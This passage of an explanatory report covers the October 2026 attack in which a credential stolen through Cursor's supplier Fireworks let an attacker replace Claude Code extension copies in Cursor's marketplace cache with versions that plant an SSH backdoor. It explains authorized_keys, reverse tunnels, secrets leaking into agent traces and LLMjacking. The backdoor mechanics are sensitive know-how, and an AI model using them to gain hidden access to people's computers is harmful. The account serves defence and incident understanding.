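# The malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October–November 2026

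## Cursor, its extensions and the attack in outline

On October 29, 2026, an attacker replaced copies of the Claude Code extension with malicious versions in the add-on marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that reads, writes and runs code on instruction. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, offers the extension so that people can use the agent inside an editor. The malicious versions tried to install a persistent SSH backdoor, which would let the attacker log in to a developer's computer remotely, even after a restart. They were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. At most 5,000 users may have received them, according to both the notice and Cursor's fuller account, *An update on our recent security incident*.

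The attack and its first disclosure both fell on October 29–30. Cursor published a fuller account on November 13, and much of the press covered it on the 14th, when the malicious versions had been gone for two weeks. Some commentators wrote early on that someone had hacked Anthropic, which Anthropic denied (Heaton, 2026, *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*). Cursor has since confirmed that Anthropic did not publish the malicious copies and that the attacker did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product.

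### Timeline

All times are Pacific.

- October 6: Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for other firms and was then a supplier to Cursor, discovered a breach of its systems, as Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported.
- October 9: Fireworks published its first bulletin, a date that comes from 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.
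- October 23–24: Attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and a day later used it to reach the company's development machines.
- October 29: The malicious versions became available at about 2:27 a.m. Cursor removed them about eleven hours later. The security notice from Cursor bears this date and names one malicious version, 2.1.313.
- October 30: At 11:30 a.m. Cursor revised the notice to name a second version, 2.1.312, and to specify the Windows and macOS builds; the revision appears in the Japanese edition, Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. The security firm Phorion published its own analysis the same day, as did Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) team of researchers.
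- November 1: Cursor blocked the last attacker activity it has seen.
- November 9: Fireworks published an updated bulletin covering both of its October incidents.
- November 13: Cursor published its fuller account, which traced the attack to an access key that Fireworks had exposed.

Cursor has not said when that key was stolen. The Fireworks entries give dates for the two incidents at the supplier, and the theft could have happened during either.

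Cursor's documents also differ slightly on when the public first heard about the attack. The November account gives October 29 in its introduction and October 30 in its list of events. The notice was revised at 11:30 a.m. on October 30, so its first version must have been public before then, less than 22 hours after Cursor removed the malicious versions.

### Cursor and its owner

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Developers use a code editor to read, change and test the files of a software project. Cursor's AI at first completed the next few lines of code, and its agents now take on whole tasks. The company that makes it, Anysphere, usually goes by the name Cursor.

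Microsoft publishes most of the source code of its free editor, VS Code, under a licence that lets anyone build on it, and Anysphere built Cursor from that code. Programmers call such a product a fork. Windsurf, Trae and Google's Antigravity are also forks of VS Code. All four look and behave much like VS Code and can run extensions written for it.

SpaceX has owned Cursor since August 14, 2026. It paid entirely in stock, at an implied value of $60 billion, and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, became a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor (2026) said the process began in April, when it announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI business to train models. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so Anthropic competes with both Cursor's agents and its parent company's models.

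Thousands of people nevertheless run Anthropic's agent inside Cursor, probably for practical reasons. A developer may like Cursor's code completion but already have an Anthropic subscription, or work for a firm that pays for one. Someone who has moved from VS Code can keep the extensions they used there. Others want two agents, so that if one gets stuck, they can try the other on the same files. Claude Code also runs in a text terminal without the extension, but the extension puts the conversation in a panel beside the code and shows the agent's proposed changes in the editor's comparison view, which many people find easier to check.

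### What an extension can do

An extension is an add-on for an editor. Some extensions only change the editor's colours, while others add support for a programming language or a whole coding agent. A developer packs the extension's code into a compressed file, called a VSIX, with a short description that gives its name, publisher and version number. The package name of Anthropic's extension, anthropic.claude-code, joins the publisher's name to the product's. To install an extension, the editor downloads the VSIX, unpacks it into a folder on the user's computer and runs the code inside.

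That code runs with few restrictions. A phone app must ask before using the camera or reading the user's contacts, but VS Code and its forks have no comparable system for extensions. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, Phorion's analysis of the attack, that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. It can open any file the user can, including source code and stored passwords, and it can start other programs and send data over the internet. This behaviour would look strange in a colour theme, but it is harder to notice in an extension for a coding agent, which reads files and runs commands as part of its ordinary work.

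In an earlier case, in 2025, a developer who used Cursor lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a malicious extension that posed as a tool for Solidity, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts. The extension fetched a script from the attackers' site, and the script installed remote-access software and programs for stealing data. According to the security company Snyk, the extension's page showed more than 50,000 downloads before it was removed. Nobody has identified a second victim.

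Unlike the Solidity victim, who had picked the wrong extension from a list of search results, the users who received the malicious Claude Code versions had the official extension from the usual place. Many of them may have done nothing on October 29. Editors of this family update extensions in the background, as Heaton notes, and nobody approves each new version. This is usually good for security, since updates carry fixes, but it also lets whoever controls the editor's update source run code on the computers of people who installed an extension months earlier.

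However, an extension can only do what the user can do, and most people do not run their editor with administrator rights. Its code can change files in the user's home folder, but it normally cannot change settings for the whole computer, such as whether remote logins are allowed.

### Why Cursor uses Open VSX

VS Code users get their extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. The open licence covers the editor's source code, but the marketplace is a separate service whose terms allow people to install its extensions only in Microsoft's own Visual Studio products. Cursor, like any fork of VS Code, therefore had to find its extensions elsewhere.

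Most forks use Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. Anyone may publish to it, and any editor may download from it. Developers who want to reach users of VS Code and its forks upload each new version to both Microsoft and Open VSX.

Not everyone does, and the gaps have caused trouble before. The security firm Koi found that Cursor and several other forks had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist on Open VSX, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. A stranger could have registered one of the missing names and uploaded malware, which the editor would have recommended to its users. Koi registered some of the names itself with harmless placeholders, and more than 500 people installed the one named after a PostgreSQL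 database tool. Cursor, Windsurf and Google fixed their editors after Koi told them, and the Eclipse Foundation added safeguards to the registry.

The October 29 attacker did not need a weakness of that sort, because Open VSX never held the malicious versions. Cursor runs its own extension marketplace, which takes packages from Open VSX and serves stored copies to users. The attacker replaced some of those copies. The attack could not reach users of VS Code itself. According to Heaton, Microsoft found that the malicious versions had never appeared on its marketplace or on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attack also did not affect the similarly named Cursor Marketplace, a separate Cursor service that offers plugins for its agents.

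### SSH, keys and the reverse tunnel

SSH, short for Secure Shell, is a standard way to log in to another computer over a network and run commands on it. Developers use it every day to manage servers. The computer that accepts logins runs a service that waits for connections, normally on port 22 (a port is a numbered entry point for network traffic). A client program on the user's computer connects to that service. The two programs first set up an encrypted connection, which protects the login and everything that follows. Laptops rarely need to accept such logins, so the service is normally off on macOS and Windows, and turning it on requires administrator rights.

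Many people log in with a pair of keys instead of a password. The keys are small pieces of data that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anybody, because it is infeasible to work out the private key from the public one. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine.

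The computer that accepts logins keeps a list of the public keys it trusts. Each user account has its own list, a plain text file called authorized_keys in a hidden folder of the user's home directory. Each line holds one key, and might look like this, with the long middle part shortened:

`ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3Nza... ana@office`

The first part gives the type of key, the second is the key itself, and the last is a label for people that has no effect on security. When Ana connects from the office, the client sends her public key and the service looks for it in the file. If the key is there, the client uses her private key to sign some data unique to that connection, so an eavesdropper who copied the signature could not use it again. The service checks the signature against the public key and lets her in without a password.

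The weak point of this arrangement is that the file belongs to the user, so any program running with the user's permissions, including an extension, can add a line to it. An attacker who adds their own public key can then log in as that user. Changing the account's password does not stop this, because the key works without it.

The attacker still has to reach the computer, and a laptop at home normally can't be reached from outside. Suppose Ana's laptop is connected to a home router. All the devices in the house share the router's one public internet address, while the laptop has only a private address, such as 192.168.1.20, which works only inside the house. The router records each connection the laptop opens to a website so that it can pass the replies back. If a stranger tries to connect from outside, the router finds no matching record and drops the connection.

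A reverse tunnel gets around this by having the laptop make the first move. Suppose Ana also rents a server with a public address, 198.51.100.9. Before leaving home she runs this command on the laptop:

`ssh -N -R 2222:localhost:22 ana@198.51.100.9`

The laptop opens an outbound connection to the server, which the router allows, and keeps it open. The part after `-R` makes the server listen on its port 2222 and forward whatever arrives there through that connection to port 22 on the laptop. From the office, Ana can now log in to the server and connect to its port 2222 to reach her laptop's SSH service, without the router having to accept an incoming connection.

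System administrators use reverse tunnels for legitimate purposes, such as repairing equipment on a customer's premises. In the attack, the server at the other end belonged to the attacker, and the malicious code tried to set up everything in Ana's example without the user's knowledge. It added a key, tried to switch on the login service and tried to open the tunnel. A working backdoor needs all three at once. If the login service is off, nothing is listening on the port the tunnel leads to, so the attacker can't use the key to log in.

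## From a supplier's exposed key to Cursor's internal systems

The attacker reached Cursor through its supplier Fireworks. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a shared file store, which contained further credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that grant access to a system). The attacker used these to move through the software services that Cursor used. Most public information about this route comes from Fireworks and Cursor, each describing its own losses, and their accounts leave gaps in how the attack passed from one company to the other.

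### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, including Cursor and the productivity software company Notion, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A supplier like this holds many of its customers' keys because its machines often have to fetch data from the customers' systems.

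When Fireworks noticed the first breach on October 6, the intruder already held some of its internal credentials. David (2026) points out in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company has not explained how the intruder got them. The credentials gave access to the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job runs a model on test questions and scores the answers. An environment variable is a named value that a program reads when it starts, and developers commonly use one to give a program a key without writing the key into its code. The intruder therefore obtained API keys and tokens, which programs use to identify themselves to online services.

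In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It revised this on November 9, after an investigation by Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of partly trained models.

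The second breach, on October 24, came through the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The intruder ran an unauthorised program on the company's development machines, which exposed more customer data. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the breach the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25, Yang reported.

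Cursor says that Fireworks exposed its key but does not say in which breach. Its statement links to the index page of Fireworks's security bulletins, which covers both breaches. The first breach yielded the right kind of credentials, and another customer, Uber, dates the misuse of its supplier's credentials to October 7. The second breach reached machines where developers worked on models, and a program that trains a model on Cursor's data would plausibly keep a key to that data there.

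The dates don't establish when the key was stolen either. The attacker had five days to get from Fireworks to Cursor's marketplace if they took the key on October 24, and more than three weeks if they took it in the first breach. Five days is short, but it could be enough for someone who uses software to find and test credentials in stolen files.

### The key and the bucket

Cursor used a storage bucket to pass data to Fireworks. A bucket is a container for files in a cloud provider's storage service, and its owner decides who may do what with the files. To give another company access, the owner can issue an access key, usually an identifier and a long secret. The other company's software signs each request with the secret. The storage service checks the signature and the key's permissions before returning the file.

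The signature doesn't show whether the software belongs to Fireworks or to a thief. An owner can add a second condition, such as accepting requests only from the supplier's network addresses. Cursor has not said whether this key had one. A limit on network addresses might not have helped, since someone already inside Fireworks's network could have sent the requests from there.

The attacker copied old records that Cursor had put in its own bucket, not in Fireworks's storage, and did not need to intercept anything on its way through Fireworks. Some of Cursor's users had their prompts exposed this way. That is consistent with Fireworks's statements that the service that runs models for customers keeps none of their data by default, and that it has no evidence that anyone took prompts or outputs from it. Cursor also says that the attacker did not see any live requests.

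### How secrets get into a trace

The bucket contained coding agent traces, which are records of an agent's sessions. A trace may include the user's prompts, the code the agent read or wrote, and the output of the commands it ran.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run commands. When the model's text contains a request to read a file, the software reads the file and adds its contents to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again, including the file, and produces the next step. A long task can repeat this loop dozens of times. The trace is a copy of the conversation, so it can contain anything the agent received.

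Suppose that Tom, who runs an online shop, asks an agent why his test site can't connect to its database. The agent runs a command that prints the site's configuration file:

```
DB_HOST=db-old.example.com
DB_USER=shop
DB_PASSWORD=mossy-kettle-41
PAYMENT_KEY=pay_live_9fK2...
```

The agent notices that the address in the first line is out of date, corrects it, and tells Tom that the site works again. Tom never typed the password into the conversation, and he may not have noticed it on the screen. But the trace now contains the password, the username, and the database's old and new addresses, which is everything a thief would need to try logging in. It also contains the key to his payment service, which was unrelated to the fault.

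The fault was in the configuration file, and the agent did nothing wrong here. An agent would have had to read the file to find the fault.

Records from other AI products can reveal less. Notion also lost chat transcripts through Fireworks, but these did not include the results of tool calls, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). A tool call is a model's request to the surrounding software, such as the request to print Tom's file, and the result is what the software returns. Without the results, most secrets in a transcript would be ones that somebody had pasted into the chat, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had entered that way.

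Cursor describes the credentials in its traces as ones "that had not been redacted". This suggests that it removed secrets from traces before sharing them but missed some, although it has not described the process. Redaction software usually looks for known patterns, so it could easily recognise Tom's payment key if the payment company starts all its keys with the same characters. His password is harder to recognise because, out of context, it could be the name of a file or a project branch. The label DB_PASSWORD identifies it here, but the agent might later use the same password in the middle of a long command, without the label.

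Even good redaction misses some secrets in a large collection of traces. For example, if 20,000 of a million traces contain a secret and the software cleans 99% of those, 200 still contain one. The real numbers are not public. Cursor says that only a tiny share of its customers had API credentials exposed, but the attacker may have needed only one working credential.

At least one did. Most of the traces came from 2025, so many of the credentials in them were probably at least nine months old. A password or key works until it expires, if it has an expiry date, or until somebody cancels it, and a developer who doesn't know that a key is in a trace has no particular reason to cancel it.

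### Which sessions Cursor stored

The traces in the bucket came from sessions with Cursor's Privacy Mode setting off, and Cursor says it was permitted to use them to train models. Such traces are useful for training because they show how real tasks went, including which of the agent's attempts failed and what finally worked. Cursor says the incident did not affect the prompts or code of people who use Privacy Mode.

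However, a user's current Privacy Mode setting may not show whether their data was in the traces, because the sessions were old. Someone who turned on Privacy Mode in 2026 could have worked without it in 2025, and Cursor has not said how it treated that case. Whether the user received a notice is better evidence, because Cursor says it identified everyone whose data was in the traces and contacted them directly.

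Privacy Mode also has little to do with the support data the attacker took later, because an email to Cursor's support team is not a coding session. Cursor has not said that this data came only from people who had the setting off. A customer who kept every session private could still have sent support a message with a key in it.

### Why read-only access did not contain the damage

Cursor had given the supplier read-only access to the bucket, in line with the usual advice to give a supplier no more access than it needs. The attacker therefore could not use the key to delete or alter the traces, or to plant malicious files among them. If the bucket had contained only harmless files, such as product photographs, the attack might have gone no further.

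But anyone who can read a file can copy it. Cursor could deactivate the key to stop further copying, but it could not take back the files the attacker already had. The attacker could search them for as long as necessary on a computer that Cursor could not monitor.

The read-only limit also did not apply to the credentials in the files, each of which carried whatever rights its issuer had given it. Someone who can only read Tom's trace can still take the password from it and log in to his database, where they may be able to change prices or delete orders. The settings of Cursor's key showed that it could read one bucket, but to know what the key put at risk, Cursor would have had to find every working credential in the bucket and check what each could do.

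### Through Cursor's software services

With credentials from the traces, the attacker got into some of the SaaS tools that Cursor used. SaaS, or software as a service, means programs that run on their provider's servers and that customers use over the internet, such as a help desk or a mailing system. A company's staff can log in to such a tool from anywhere, and so can a thief with the right credential. Cursor has not named the tools, but it has listed what the attacker accessed in them:

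- archived source code repositories that were not in production, some of which contained business contact information
- a limited amount of customer support data and email conversations
- product usage figures and contact details
- summaries of some conversations with coding agents
- some credentials that users had sent to the support team.

The list suggests the tools included a help desk, a service for storing code and something for analytics or sales, though one product can do more than one of these jobs.

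Cursor says that the traces contained some customers' API credentials, and that the attacker started with those credentials and reached Cursor's own tools, but it doesn't explain how. A customer's key to a payment service, for example, would not normally open Cursor's help desk. The most likely explanation is that Cursor's employees use Cursor for work, so some of the traces recorded their sessions and keys. A contractor's sessions could also have exposed keys to Cursor's tools. Cursor has not said whose credentials these were or how many the attacker had to try.

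Secrets end up in support emails much as they do in traces. A customer whose connection keeps failing copies the settings, including any keys, into a message to show what is wrong, and the message stays in the help desk after the problem is solved. Anyone who gets into the help desk can search years of correspondence for keys. These would mostly open the customers' systems, so a breach of one company's support tool can lead to breaches at companies that never dealt with Fireworks.

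Archived source code is more likely to contain a company's own keys. Developers sometimes write a key into a program while testing it and forget to take it out. Removing it later may not be enough, because the systems that store source code keep earlier versions of each file, which still contain the key. Few people look at archived projects, so an old key can go unnoticed there for a long time.

In Cursor's internal data, the attacker found the most important credential, which let them put files in the marketplace cache. This cache holds the copies of extensions that Cursor serves to its users. Cursor has not said where in the data the credential was. The archived code seems a more likely place than the support emails, because the credential gave access to Cursor's own infrastructure rather than a customer's.

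Cursor says the attacker never accessed its production systems or the separate code hosting system from which it builds and releases its editor. It also found no exposure of its release signing keys, which it uses to mark updates as genuine. If the attacker had been able to tamper with the editor, Cursor users who had never installed Claude Code would also have been at risk.

### The attackers

Fireworks attributes the October 6 breach to a known, financially motivated criminal group. Greig, 杨 and Claims Journal all report this, but none names the group.

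The evidence about who carried out the second breach is weaker. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks linked the group to the early October incident but did not say who was responsible for the later one. 杨 describes the two breaches as stages of a single attack by one group. Greig quotes Fireworks as writing that "the unauthorized third party" reached its development machines. That phrase could mean the same intruder as before, but it is weak evidence for an attribution. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Cursor, Notion and Uber.

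Cursor has not said who attacked it. It refers to one attacker throughout, from the theft of the key to the malicious extension, and it has seen logs that outsiders have not. But criminals sell stolen credentials to one another, so whoever used Cursor's key may not have broken into Fireworks to get it.

### LLMjacking

Fireworks has said that its breaches belong to a wider series of attacks known as LLMjacking, which the cloud security company Sysdig defines as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted large language models through stolen credentials or exposed access points. Sysdig dates the first published cases to mid-2024. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

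Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) appeared on November 2, a week before Fireworks's second bulletin. It draws on attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, had investigated that year. According to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), the attackers typically began with a stolen credential, such as a key to a model provider or a token for a cloud account or the code hosting site GitHub. They then looked for more credentials and ways to extend their permissions, much as the attacker did at Cursor.

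Sugue (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several cases the attackers switched on model services the organisation had never activated, so a victim did not have to be a user of AI. The attackers then used the models themselves or sold access to others. The resellers run gateways, which the researchers call "LLM Mixers", that combine many stolen keys behind one address. The gateway passes each customer's request to a model provider under one of the keys, and the provider charges the key's owner.

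One such gateway offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. Covering that sum would have taken some 16,000 monthly payments, so the business makes sense only if somebody else pays for the models. Some victims incurred over $100,000 in charges in a day, and in one case attackers made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours. Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts, and watched the cloud provider's billing page to see what the victim was paying.

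Companies that serve software developers were frequent targets that autumn. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that all three companies, which provide services such as user login and application hosting, had disclosed breaches by November 4. Arghire described hackers who stole AI access tokens for LLMjacking and used AI tools to speed up their attacks. The similar methods do not show that one group was responsible. Muncaster wrote that Google saw diverse criminal groups at work across North America, South America and Asia Pacific, some specialising in breaking in and others in reselling the access.

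We can only infer why the attacker went on to target users of the Claude Code extension. A group that resells model access would have good reason to break into developers' computers, which often hold keys to several AI services, and people who install an extension for a paid coding agent are especially likely to have such a key. But these computers also hold source code, passwords for company systems and sometimes cryptocurrency, and a persistent backdoor would help a thief steal any of these. The attacker may not have planned to target Cursor when the first breach began, and may have turned to its marketplace only after finding a credential that gave access to it.

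## How the malicious versions entered Cursor's marketplace

The attacker used the credential from Cursor's internal data to put altered copies of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace cache, and Cursor delivered them like any other update. Cursor did not explain this publicly for two weeks, and some people who examined the malware initially thought it had come from Open VSX or Anthropic.

### The usual route of an update

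Anthropic gives each new version of the extension the next number, such as 2.1.313, and packs it into VSIX files. Each type of computer needs its own file because the extension includes a ready-to-run program, and a program built for a Mac will not run on Windows. Anthropic then uploads the files to Microsoft's marketplace and to Open VSX. On Open VSX, an account needs rights to the anthropic namespace (the part of the package name before the dot) to publish under it, so a stranger can't normally upload a new version of anthropic.claude-code.

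Cursor's marketplace copies the new package from Open VSX into its cache. Many download services do this because a cached copy usually reaches the user faster and remains available if the original server goes down.

The editor on the user's computer keeps track of which extensions it has and in which versions. From time to time it checks the marketplace for higher numbers. If it finds one, it downloads the VSIX for that type of computer and unpacks it into a folder with a name like this:

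`anthropic.claude-code-2.1.313-darwin-arm64`

The next time the editor loads its extensions, it runs the main file in that folder, extension.js.

Much of the checking along this route happens when a package is uploaded to Open VSX. The safeguards that the Eclipse Foundation added after the research in Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* make it harder to publish a bad package there, but they don't affect a file that Cursor has already copied.

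Registries and caches also rely on the convention that a published version never changes. If Anthropic finds a mistake in 2.1.313, it publishes the fix as 2.1.314 and leaves the old file alone. A cache that already holds 2.1.313 therefore does not need to fetch it again, so an altered copy can stay there until somebody notices. Cursor has not described when its own cache fetches packages, but the malicious copies stayed in it for about eleven hours.

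### What the attacker replaced

According to Cursor, the attacker placed the malicious copies "directly on the cache" that serves the marketplace. The attacker did not need Anthropic's publishing account or access to Open VSX to do this. Unlike the read-only key exposed by Fireworks, this credential could write files, so the attacker could now harm people whose data had never been in Cursor's traces.

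Cursor has not said whether the credential covered the whole cache. If it did, the attacker could have altered any extension that Cursor served. Cursor checked the other extensions and found them all authentic.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the unpacked extension matched the normal one, including its bundled program, except for extension.js. The attacker had inserted 66 lines at the top of that file, before Anthropic's own code, so the editor ran the attacker's lines first and then started Claude Code as usual. The inserted code also suppressed nearly all of its own errors, so Claude Code would still load if part of the attack failed.

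As Snyk described, the fake Solidity extension of 2025 was on Open VSX itself, under a name its makers had chosen. The registry stopped it by taking down the listing on July 2. In October 2026, by contrast, Open VSX had no malicious listing to take down, and only Cursor could remove the files.

### The affected versions and builds

The attacker altered two versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Cursor's revised notice lists four packages, a Windows build and a macOS build of each version. The Windows builds are labeled win32-x64. Win32 is an old name that programmers still use for Windows in general, and x64 refers to the 64-bit processors that Intel and AMD make. The macOS builds are labeled darwin-arm64. Darwin is the core of macOS, and the arm64 build is for Macs with Apple silicon, Apple's own processors, which all new Macs have used since 2023.

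| Computer | Label of the matching build | Altered versions Cursor lists |
|---|---|---|
| Windows PC with an Intel or AMD processor | win32-x64 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Mac with Apple silicon | darwin-arm64 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Mac with an Intel processor | darwin-x64 | none |
| Windows PC with an ARM processor | win32-arm64 | none |
| Linux computer | linux-x64 or linux-arm64 | none |

The editor downloads the build that fits the computer, so people who use Linux or an Intel Mac probably received Anthropic's own code on October 29, but Cursor has not explicitly said so. Its statement about authentic extensions concerns other products and does not mention this extension's other builds. The introduction to its notice refers to macOS without excluding Intel Macs. Cursor's check for the attacker's key is quick, so it is worth running on an Intel Mac if the editor updated the extension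 that day.

Cursor lists no package that would have delivered the malicious code to a Linux computer, although the code contains instructions for Linux. Hall reported those instructions on October 30, and Cursor's notice names files that the code would leave on a Linux computer. The attacker seems to have written one piece of code for three operating systems and inserted it into every malicious package. The code checks which system it is on and follows the matching instructions. Cursor gives a single hash for the malicious code in both versions. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one.)

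The extension's build can also differ from the laptop's operating system. A developer with a Windows laptop may use Cursor to work on files inside WSL, a Linux system that runs within Windows, or on a remote Linux server. Cursor then usually installs the extension's Linux build where the files are. The laptop may also have the Windows build, so a developer who thinks of their work as "on Linux" could still have received a malicious package.

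It is not clear why the attacker altered two versions, since an editor normally fetches the newest one and an older version goes mainly to people who have chosen to stay on it. Version 2.1.312 may still have been the newest when the attacker began, or the attacker may have altered whichever recent copies were in the cache. Ars Technica, The Register and Phorion all named only 2.1.313 at first, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor also named only 2.1.313 at first, although the Windows hash in its first notice turned out to belong to 2.1.312.

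### How automatic updates delivered the malware

According to anoni.net, Phorion's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes a setting. The attacker only had to put the files where Cursor gets extension updates and wait for users' copies of the editor to install them.

Suppose a developer has version 2.1.311 of the Claude Code extension installed. When she opens Cursor on the morning of October 29, the editor checks the marketplace and downloads version 2.1.313. When she reopens the window that afternoon, the editor loads the new version and runs the attacker's code. She has not visited the marketplace or approved an update, and she may not know which version she has.

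In Britain, the malicious versions were available from 9:27 a.m. to 8:35 p.m., which covers almost all of an ordinary working day. In New York, they were available from 5:27 a.m. to 4:35 p.m. In Asia, most of the period fell in the evening and at night. The timing suited the attacker because many editors in Europe and the Americas would have been open and checking for updates, but nobody knows whether the attacker chose it for this reason.

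Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, told The Hacker News that "it was pulled very quickly," but that anyone with automatic updates switched on could still have received the malware (*Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor*, 2026). Eleven hours is a short time for a malicious package to be available, but automatic updates can deliver it to people who never looked for it, so it can do more harm per hour.

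The attacker reused existing version numbers, which probably protected some people. An editor that already has 2.1.313 doesn't download an update unless the marketplace has a higher version. If Mia's colleague had installed the genuine 2.1.313 before the attacker replaced it, the colleague's editor would have kept the genuine copy all day. This fits Cursor's instructions, which are for people who installed or updated the extension during those eleven hours. Users can't identify a malicious copy by its version number alone, because the attacker's 2.1.313 has the same number as Anthropic's.

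### Why users had no reason for suspicion

On October 29, the malicious copy had Anthropic's name and a plausible next version number, so the usual advice to check an extension's publisher, prefer official products and beware of lookalikes would have led a careful user to it.

Using the extension would not have revealed the malicious code. Claude Code opened in its usual panel and answered normally, because the extension included all of Anthropic's code. The attacker's code ran in the background without opening a window. A user might have noticed a strange network connection or a new entry in the list of trusted SSH keys, but few people check either without a reason.

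A user could have found the difference by downloading the same version from Open VSX and comparing the two files, but hardly anyone does this for an automatic update, or could reasonably be expected to. Software can check for changes instead, for instance by verifying a package's digital signature before installing it. Any checks Cursor's editor made that day did not stop it from installing the altered packages.

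### Early reports pointed to Open VSX

On October 30, OpenSourceMalware reported that a malicious version 2.1.313 had appeared on Open VSX. It named the Anthropic employee who owned the extension's listing there, but said it did not know whether that person or another part of the publishing process had been compromised. The site also issued what it called a precautionary threat report for 2.1.313 on Microsoft's marketplace, where it had confirmed nothing malicious.

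The post's evidence was a folder containing an unpacked copy of the extension. This was enough to show what the malware did, and other analysts found the same behaviour, but it was much weaker evidence of where the malware came from. The post says that the origin of the folder "is not established" and that the findings do not prove a compromise of Anthropic's official release. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, it says that the sample came from Open VSX. These statements contradict each other, and readers were more likely to remember the one near the top.

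An extension's files include its publisher, name and version, but they don't reliably identify the server that delivered it. Cursor gets its packages from the Open VSX registry, so a package from Cursor's cache would look much like one from the registry itself. Anyone who knew this usual route and had a malicious package could reasonably, but mistakenly, have guessed that the problem started at the registry.

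Other people could check that guess. If the attacker had uploaded the package to Open VSX, the registry would have had a record, and users of Windsurf and other editors that rely on Open VSX would have been in danger too. If the attacker had taken over Anthropic's whole release process, malicious copies would probably have appeared on Microsoft's marketplace as well. If somebody had tampered with Cursor's copies alone, the malware would have appeared only in Cursor.

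Registry records were more useful than the malware for tracing where the malicious versions had been distributed, because a registry usually keeps each version's arrival time and a hash of each file, which show whether it ever held a particular package. In *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace*, published on October 30, 2026, the software security company Socket examined the registry records and the first claims about distribution. Socket's headline placed the malicious version in Cursor's marketplace. Microsoft's finding that neither its own marketplace nor npm had ever held the malicious versions supported this.

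Phorion also changed its account. According to anoni.net, it first referred to Open VSX and corrected this to Cursor's marketplace on October 30. In the corrected post, Hall writes that Cursor removed the release from its own marketplace and also pulled 2.1.313 from npm and the VS Code registry. Cursor runs neither of those services, so Anthropic or the services' operators more likely removed those copies. Given Microsoft's finding, the copies were presumably clean and removed as a precaution. But people following events that day could easily have taken the simultaneous removals as proof that all of these sources had carried malware.

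The word "official" added to the confusion. Phorion and The Hacker News used it in their headlines, and Phorion's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace. It would have looked that way to a user, because the marketplace lists the extension under Anthropic's name and serves the package from its cache. A replaced package therefore appears under the same name even if nobody has accessed Anthropic's account.

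### Anthropic's response and version 2.1.314

An independent security researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked" on October 30. A member of Anthropic's technical staff denied this on X. According to anoni.net's summary of the denial, which The Register also quoted, nobody had compromised Anthropic's systems or its employees' laptops, the versions on its official channels were fine, and only Cursor users were affected. The staff member wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish a tampered copy that Anthropic had neither built nor released. The researcher later added this response to the October 30 post.

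Anthropic's denial turned out to be right, but readers on October 30 had good reason to want more evidence, since Anthropic had an interest in the answer and could have been wrong about its own systems before it had time to investigate. Cursor, which had no interest in taking the blame for Anthropic, provided better evidence. It had already said in its first notice that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version and that Cursor had no evidence of a problem with the official distribution.

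Anthropic had published a new version, 2.1.314, to both Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace by October 30, according to The Hacker News. The independent researcher told Ars Technica that this version came out several hours after the malicious one. Neither outlet reported whether Anthropic brought the release forward because of the attack.

A higher version number was useful in any case, because an editor with the malicious 2.1.313 would not replace it with the genuine 2.1.313. The automatic updates that had delivered the malware would instead install 2.1.314, replacing the altered extension.

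Updating the extension would not remove the files and settings that the attacker's code had already put elsewhere on the computer. The Register and the researcher both warned of this at the time. A user who opened the extensions panel in November and saw a clean, current version could still have the attacker's key on their computer.

### How Cursor settled the question

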